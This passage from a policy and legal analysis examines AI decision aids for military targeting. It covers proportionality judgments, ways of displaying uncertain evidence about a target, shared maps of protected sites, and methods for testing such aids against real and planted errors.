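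"Excessive" is a standard, which on Woodcock's view people apply by reasoning about the particular case, unlike a rule such as a speed limit, which a driver can obey by comparing two numbers. A program trained on past cases assesses a new attack by its resemblance to them. It also has to put harm and advantage on a common scale that does not exist, and it cannot value a human life as a mortal being can. A commander who relies on such a program when it recommends an attack as proportionate has replaced legal reasoning with the program's output, even if the commander still formally makes the final decision.

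Woodcock extends part of this argument to aids that only supply information. Deciding which facts are relevant is part of the legal judgment, so a program that selects ten reports out of a thousand has already influenced the result. If nobody can explain the selection, the commander may be unable to judge how much weight to give the reports or to justify the attack afterwards.

The argument about context is weaker than it was in 2023, because current language models can read a whole case file and discuss the facts in it. The better ones in Li and colleagues' test identified most of the legal constraints without being told to look for a particular one. The argument about responsibility does not depend on how capable the software is. A model might write an excellent paragraph on why an attack is proportionate, and a commander might sign it without having weighed anything. The law requires those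 who plan or decide on the attack to do that weighing. Dorsey's concern about anchoring also applies to a persuasive paragraph as well as to a number.

### What the defenders can answer

People also use substitutes for judgment. Markus Gunneflo of Lund University treats legal commentaries on proportionality as an "analogue form of decision support" and argues that thinking about proportionality already builds on cost-benefit analysis. The Israeli officers reportedly applied one limit on civilian deaths to every junior suspect, a cruder formula than Kwik and colleagues' because it had no term for military advantage. These examples show that unaided officers do not always reason as Woodcock describes, but software might not bring them closer to doing so, because a program could apply the same crude limit to many more attacks.

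Chapa (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* that military institutions have a moral duty, whenever possible, to help commanders predict the good and harm an attack will do. This duty is a good reason to improve estimates of who is in a building, but it doesn't require a program to decide whether their deaths would be excessive.

Explicit rules have the further advantage that outsiders can inspect them, and the 2023 paper happens to provide an example. Zurek and colleagues replace IH with Civ, a score that rises as civilians suffer less. Their proportionality test, as printed, is

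MA ≤ *p* × Civ

If civilian harm stays the same, an attack on a more valuable target is more likely to fail this test, when it should be less likely to. This is probably a slip, because their minimisation formula and their description of the rule both treat advantage correctly. Any reader can find the mistake by trying a few numbers. A similar mistake in a neural network would not appear on any one line, so testers would have to discover it from its effects. But inspection works only for the part of the system that people wrote as rules. It would not reveal that the annotators had undervalued a museum, or that the program had missed the guests on the third floor.

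### An aid that may only object

A more modest proposal is to let software find reasons against an attack but never declare one lawful. The law gives some support to this asymmetry because an attack has to satisfy every legal condition. One well-supported fact, such as the building now being a school, can therefore be enough to stop it. To declare an attack lawful, the program would have to settle all the conditions, including whether the expected harm is excessive. A mistaken objection usually leads to another check or a lost opportunity.

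If an aid can flag an attack as possibly unlawful but never call one lawful, officers still have to decide what the absence of a flag means. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed attacks would be unlawful, and that the aid flags 90 of these and 45 of the lawful ones. Of the 865 attacks it doesn't flag, ten are unlawful. The chance that an attack is unlawful is 10% before the aid runs and about 1.2% if the aid doesn't flag it. The absence of a flag is therefore evidence that an attack is lawful, even if the manual states otherwise. This is true of any aid whose flags are informative, so designers can't prevent it by withholding the word "lawful".

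Whether this does harm depends on how officers respond. Suppose a full human review catches 80% of unlawful attacks and a quick glance catches 20%. Also suppose that officers stop every unlawful attack the aid objects to, and that officers and the aid miss different things. The table shows how many of the 100 unlawful attacks would go ahead.

| | Aid detects 90% | Aid detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full review without the aid | 20 | 20 |
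| Aid, then full review of the rest | 2 | 14 |
| Aid, then a quick glance at the rest | 8 | 56 |

Even officers who treat the aid's silence as clearance let fewer unlawful attacks through than before if the aid is good, but almost three times as many if it is poor. In this example, an aid that detects 75% of unlawful attacks leaves the number they let through unchanged. In Li and colleagues' test, the larger models identified 70% to 90% of the legal constraints and the small ones 25% to 30%, but the scenarios described the relevant facts. Detection would be lower where the file was wrong.

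The gain from the good aid could also disappear if faster reviews led to more attacks. If officers used the saved time to review 4,000 proposals instead of 1,000, with the same share unlawful, 32 unlawful attacks would go ahead, up from the original 20.

The asymmetry can therefore hold as a rule about authority, under which an objection requires someone to look again but the lack of one does not excuse anyone from verifying the target. An army would have to enforce that rule, for example by giving officers as much time for targets without objections as for targets with them, and by regularly adding test cases that the aid is known to miss. It would also have to make sure that reviewers used sources the aid had not searched. At Minab, an aid that consulted only the official target database would have raised no objection, and an officer who checked the target against the same database would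 have found nothing wrong.

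## Possible outputs compared on one example

An officer reviewing a target can question only the evidence he sees, so the form of an aid's output matters as well as its accuracy. This section compares the main forms of output using one invented building. The enemy built it as a supply depot beside a barracks, at the edge of a town. The official target database lists it as "military storage", but nobody has verified its use for nine years. A satellite image from last week shows a new fence between the building and the barracks. On three weekdays this month, drone video showed about 30 people in ordinary clothes arriving in the morning and leaving in the afternoon. Two months ago, an informant reported army trucks unloading there at night.

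The army may still keep ammunition in the building and employ civilian staff there. But the building may also have become a school, a workshop or a clinic.

### Why two analysts can agree on 56%

If 2% of military sites change use each year, as in the Minab example, the old entry alone gives an 83% chance of military use, or odds of about 5 to 1. The fence and the visitors lower those odds and the informant's report raises them, though analysts could disagree about how much. Suppose the report triples the odds for an analyst who believes the informant and leaves them unchanged for one who does not. The table shows the resulting probability of military use, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent.

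| How much likelier the fence and visitors are at a civilian site | Informant disregarded | Informant believed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 56% | 79% |
| 12 times | 29% | 56% |

Two analysts could arrive at 56% for opposite reasons. One believes the informant but takes the fence and visitors as strong signs of civilian use. The other ignores the informant and thinks armies often fence off their stores and hire local staff. An officer who saw only "56%" would not know whether to question the informant again or to find out who the visitors are.

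### Six ways to show the same evidence

The simplest display is a label with one score, such as "military storage site, 97%". The 97% comes from a vision model that recognised a warehouse, while the word "military" comes from the nine-year-old entry. Because the screen shows them as one result, a reviewer could easily read 97% as the probability of military use, and he would not learn that there is a new fence.

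"In military use now: 56%, range 29% to 79%" is at least an estimate of the right thing. The reviewer can tell from the wide range that analysts could reasonably disagree, and testers could check such figures for calibration if they had enough cases. But the reviewer still cannot see how old the entry is, or that much of the range depends on one informant.

An aid could instead display a word and a separate rating, such as "military use likely; evidence weak". On the American intelligence scale, 56% and 79% both fall just inside the range for "likely". The rating is more useful than the word here because "weak" gives the reviewer a reason to ask for more evidence. He would still need to know whether the evidence is weak because it is old, conflicting or sparse.

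A fourth display lists the statuses that the evidence still allows. For the depot, these might be military storage, a school or other civilian use, a clinic, and mixed military and civilian use. The list omits an empty building because the depot has visitors. This is the only display so far that would alert the reviewer to a possible clinic, which would have special protection.

Conformal prediction could guarantee how often such a list includes the true status, but the calibration step described in *Personalised Uncertainty Quantification in Artificial Intelligence* would require many past cases in which the building's use is known. Without those cases, the list is only the analysts' opinion about what they cannot rule out, and it gives remote possibilities the same prominence as strong ones.

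A dated record sets out the evidence itself:

| Evidence | Date | Source | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry as "military storage" | Use last assessed nine years ago; coordinates edited last year | Official target database | Military use |
| The same entry | Copied last year | A second database | Nothing further |
| New fence on the barracks side | Last week | Satellite image | Civilian use, though depots have fences too |
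| About 30 daytime visitors, no uniforms | Three weekdays this month | Drone video | Civilian use, or civilian staff at a depot |
| Army trucks unloading at night | Two months ago | One informant | Military use |
| Gap: night-time activity | – | Nobody has watched | – |
| Gap: lists of schools and clinics | – | Nobody has checked | – |

This table shows a reviewer that the two database entries are one piece of evidence and that nobody looked at the building again for last year's edit. Software could compile most of the table, but a person has to judge the sources. Alternatives Humanitaires describes a humanitarian AI tool, GANNET, that took in propaganda from Myanmar's government because it resembled ordinary crisis information. People caught the propaganda only after it had entered the tool's analysis. An enemy could similarly put up a website for a school that does not exist.

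Finally, the aid could hold the target back until someone has done certain checks, such as watching the building for three nights and consulting lists of schools and clinics. The night watch would probably be worth the delay. Suppose that trucks deliver military stores on 40% of nights if the army uses the building, and never if it doesn't. Observers watching a working depot for three nights would then have a 78% chance of seeing at least one delivery. Seeing one would be strong evidence of military use, while seeing none would lower the 56% estimate to about 21%.

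The next table compares the displays on six questions that follow from the law and the cases. "In part" means the answer depends on what the designers add.

| Display | Keeps class apart from status? | Shows age, source and disagreement? | Starts from civilian status? | Shows what would resolve the doubt? | Leaves legal and value judgments to a named person? | Can be checked later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
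| Single score | No | No | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Probability with a range | Yes | Disagreement only | No | No | In part | Yes, over many cases |
| Likelihood word and evidence rating | Yes | In part | No | In part | In part | Roughly |
| Set of possible statuses | Yes | No | In part | In part | In part | Yes |
| Dated record with gaps | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Refusal until checks are done | In part | In part | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, for whether the checks took place |

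No display assigns responsibility unless its designers add a field for the name of the person who decides. The refusal also needs careful wording, because an officer may mistake the completed checks for a finding that the attack is lawful.

Presuming civilian status is less simple for this building than for a house, because Additional Protocol I applies its presumption to objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", and someone could argue that a depot is not one. But that argument assumes the building is still a depot, which is what the reviewer has to find out. The revised American manual avoids this circularity because its presumption covers objects in general.

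The dated record does best in the comparison, but an officer with forty targets to review will not read forty tables. A better design would show a short statement first, with the record one click away. For the depot, the statement could be: "Presumed civilian. Built as a depot; use last assessed nine years ago. Military use perhaps 30–80% likely. School or clinic not ruled out. Three nights of surveillance would probably help." The name of the officer who has to decide would appear below the statement.

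### What institutions have recommended

The most detailed published recommendations are in an annex to the ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. The ICRC wants interfaces to present information coherently, without overwhelming users, and to let them challenge an output. Users should be able to see how the system gets from inputs to outputs, how much weight it gives each dataset and how current the data are. Humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and users must cross-check outputs against all other reasonably available information and never base a legal assessment on an output alone.

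Showing how current the data is would reveal that the depot's entry is nine years old, provided that developers used the date of the last assessment rather than the last edit. The ICRC does not specify which date to show, or ask for a display that begins with civilian status.

In their report for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun similarly think that efforts to reduce risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard inaccurate outputs. They also want armed forces to make particular people responsible for weighing and communicating outputs. They ask whether relying on probabilistic advice could erode the precautionary nature of the law. An officer might compare 56% with a threshold and accept the other 44% as a risk of the attack, when the duty to verify should make him check again.

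British research suggests that displays should be simpler. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with intelligence staff and a tabletop exercise with senior officials. The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes, and trusted its findings more when other, interpretable sources confirmed them. Their knowledge of AI varied widely. A few asked how the models had been trained, while one felt unable to decide at all because they knew too little about AI.

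Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording, with a plain assessment for everyone and technical detail on request. They also recommend that analysts condense a model's technical measures into two, its accuracy and its historic consistency, and combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence. A single rating may suit a minister who relies on an analyst's finished report, but it suits targeting less well, because whoever has to verify the target needs to know what is wrong with the evidence. An accurate and consistent model could earn a high rating while drawing on a database that nobody had updated for nine years.

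The table separates published proposals from inferences based on the law, the cases and the experiments.

| Feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| Show the age of the data and the weight given to them | Published: ICRC |
| Let users challenge outputs | Published: ICRC; Blanchard and Bruun |
| Put a plain assessment first, with technical detail on request | Published: Hughes and colleagues, for strategic decisions |
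| Keep likelihood apart from the quality of the evidence | Published: US intelligence standards, for intelligence reports |
| Date the last assessment of use separately from the last edit | Inference from Minab |
| Begin with "presumed civilian" | Inference from the legal rule on doubt |
| List every status not yet ruled out | Inference from research on prediction sets |
| Name the check most likely to change the estimate | Inference from the duty to verify and the War College experiment |
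| Hold the target until a named officer records the checks | Inference from the bypassed warnings before the Minab strike |

The closest published idea to a hold is the ICRC's proposal to preserve "tactical patience" by slowing some stages of planning to give people time to deliberate.

Some critics think better displays don't address the main problem. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues against relying on such systems to identify and select targets, because they infer from past behaviour and may not be able to judge the circumstances at the time of an attack. However, the depot's old label has the same weakness, and an army that switched off the aid would still have the label. The argument is stronger against software that produces new suspects or targets than against software that checks an existing list for mistakes.

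### The costs of looking again

The most practical objection to a dated record or a hold is that checking takes time. Jan Egeland writes in the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a Norwegian Refugee Council report (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), that AI systems can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them. If an aid proposed 100 targets a day and each needed two hours of checking, an army would need 25 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Ten analysts could check only 40. A commander who wants to attack all 100 has in effect decided to attack 60 without that check. A better screen would not give the analysts more time, but the commander could add analysts or have the aid propose fewer targets.

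Because the depot cannot move, analysts could also do much of the work in peacetime and update the assessment later. A patrol under fire from a building has no such opportunity, so the aid should immediately show the one or two facts most likely to prevent a mistake, such as a clinic at that address. It should not make soldiers fill in a form before they defend themselves.

Delay can also do harm when the target turns out to be lawful. If a tenth of the depot's ammunition leaves during the three nights, the delay gives up roughly a tenth of the military advantage, and that ammunition may be used to kill the attacker's troops. But on the 56% estimate, attacking immediately has a 44% chance of hitting a building that is not in military use. For a mobile rocket launcher, waiting three nights could mean losing the target altogether. Commanders therefore have to be able to lift a hold, with a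 recorded reason. An absolute block would prevent them from weighing the risk to friendly forces, which the American, British and French positions all allow them to consider.

If every entry triggered a hold, officers would probably learn to lift holds out of habit, as doctors override most drug alerts. Designers could reserve holds for cases where a feasible check might change the decision. The depot qualifies because the night watch could move the estimate a long way in either direction, but a building that analysts had already watched for a month probably would not qualify.

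The figures may seem more exact than they are. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from those involving human interactions, for which there are no accurate models or directly observed data. An engineer can test how a wall responds to a blast, but nobody has measured how much more often new fences appear around former depots than around working ones, so the "12 times" in the example is a judgment. Displaying "about 30% to 80%" instead of "29% to 79%" would imply less precision, and letting the reviewer remove the informant's report and watch the estimate change would show him where the range came from.

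Filling in records can also become routine, with an officer pasting the same words into every form. This is harder if the form requires facts that someone can check, such as which image the officer opened, when it was taken and what the new fence separates. An army could audit a random 5% of forms against the images. An officer who invented 100 entries would have a 99% chance of having at least one audited. Audits would not catch an officer who looked at the right image but misunderstood it.

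### Sharing data on protected sites

The quickest way to resolve the doubt about the depot might be to ask whoever uses it. If it is a clinic, its staff already know, and the difficulty is getting that information to the attacker in a form he trusts.

After the Security Council adopted Resolution 2286 (2016) on health care in war, the UN Secretary-General recommended mapping medical staff, transport and facilities and updating the information regularly. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) proposes a network called PAUSE to do this and more. It would use a shared message format, the Whiteflag protocol, to report protected sites and changes in their status. AI would combine reports from different sources, and a distributed ledger (a record held in many places at once) would preserve the messages so that nobody could later deny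 having sent them.

The ledger could prove that a clinic reported its position, but not that the report was true. Another party would still have to confirm that the building was a clinic.

Accurate data are not enough either. As Devitt and colleagues recount, US forces hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition repeatedly hit hospitals in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their locations and were on No Strike Lists. Most of the Yemeni attacks happened during dynamic targeting, when forces choose targets at short notice and may not consult the list. Visible emblems also failed, partly because a pilot using an infrared sensor may not recognise a red crescent by its colour. A shared map would therefore need to appear automatically on the screen where officers choose targets. For the depot, "clinic registered here in March, confirmed by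 a relief agency in June" would be far more useful than a more precise probability.

The same map could help an attacker who wants to hit hospitals. Devitt and colleagues cite *New York Times* evidence that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities intentionally. As a safeguard, a trusted organisation could hold the map and answer only whether a protected site lay within, say, 200 metres of a given point. But 625 such queries, one every 200 metres, would be enough to map a town five kilometres square. The organisation could limit and log queries, but armies would then have to disclose where they were considering strikes. An army that wants to keep its plans secret will ask for the whole map, and a threatened hospital has most reason to refuse to share that. No technical design removes this conflict, so hospitals need a real choice about whether to share their location. A site's absence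 from the map must not count as evidence that it is military.

Diplomatic work continues. In a joint call published in May (WHO, 2026), the heads of the WHO, the ICRC and Médecins Sans Frontières said the situation was even worse than when the Security Council adopted the resolution. The ICRC's *A collective step forward* (2026) introduces an outcome document on protecting hospitals. States have also prepared wider guidance on respect for the law ahead of a December conference in Jordan, according to the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026).

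### Testing an aid when the truth is often missing

If the army bombs the depot, it may never learn whether the building held ammunition or a classroom. The ICRC recommends testing decision aids under conditions that include realistic civilian behaviour and enemy deception, and recording the tests' limits where users can see them. It does not explain how to establish the correct legal status. Three methods could each supply part of the answer, though this is an inference, and using them for this purpose is not an established practice.

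One way to test an aid is to reuse old cases in which investigators eventually found out what a building was. Testers would give the aid only the evidence available on the day of the decision and compare its output with the later finding. A famous case such as Minab may be in a language model's training data, so testers would have to disguise names and locations or use unpublished files. They would also need many cases, because even with 250 buildings rated close to 80%, chance alone could shift the observed rate by about five percentage points either way. Armies mostly investigate strikes that draw complaints, so the test would miss mistakes that nobody reported.

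Comparing displays takes fewer cases. An army could randomly assign officers to see the depot and similar closed cases in one of the six formats, then count how often they approved an attack on a civilian building, rejected a lawful attack or asked for the right check. This would measure decisions directly, unlike most of the experiments on probability words.

Planted errors test whether people and software catch mistakes. In an exercise, testers might change 50 of 1,000 database entries so that schools and clinics appear as depots. If reviewers find 40 of the 50, they have caught 80%. If they also find 60 real errors, the database probably had about 75 real errors, so about 15 remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which is doubtful if testers plant only obvious errors, such as mislabeled playgrounds. The altered entries must stay out of any database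 that could be used for a real strike.

After real attacks, independent investigations can establish who died and what a building was used for, but usually not what an intelligence officer heard in an intercepted call or what was in a locked cellar. For the Minab strike, Airwars (2026) went through dozens of sources, identified victims by name, reconstructed family trees, and recorded at least 157 deaths.

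Even the identity of an attacker can remain in dispute. After the *New York Times* documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, the head of US Central Command denied American involvement in 38 of them, all except the Minab school, according to Airwars. Testers should keep such cases separate instead of counting them as successes. If investigators find that 60 of 100 targets were military and 15 were civilian, and cannot resolve the other 25, the error rate is between 15% and 40%. An army that dropped the unresolved cases would report 20%, and one that counted them as correct would report 15%.

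Any result can also go out of date. Viveros Álvarez warns that an advertised success rate may be misleading because some systems keep learning from changing data. The ICRC wants developers to retest an aid whenever its use or function changes, and armed forces to be able to suspend it when reviews reveal a problem. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson goes further and proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review of the data and approvals is complete. An automatic rule would keep commanders from delaying the suspension of a faulty aid because they were busy. But civilians might be no safer if officers went back to using the same old database without the aid, so the suspension would have to cover the database's unverified entries as well as the software.
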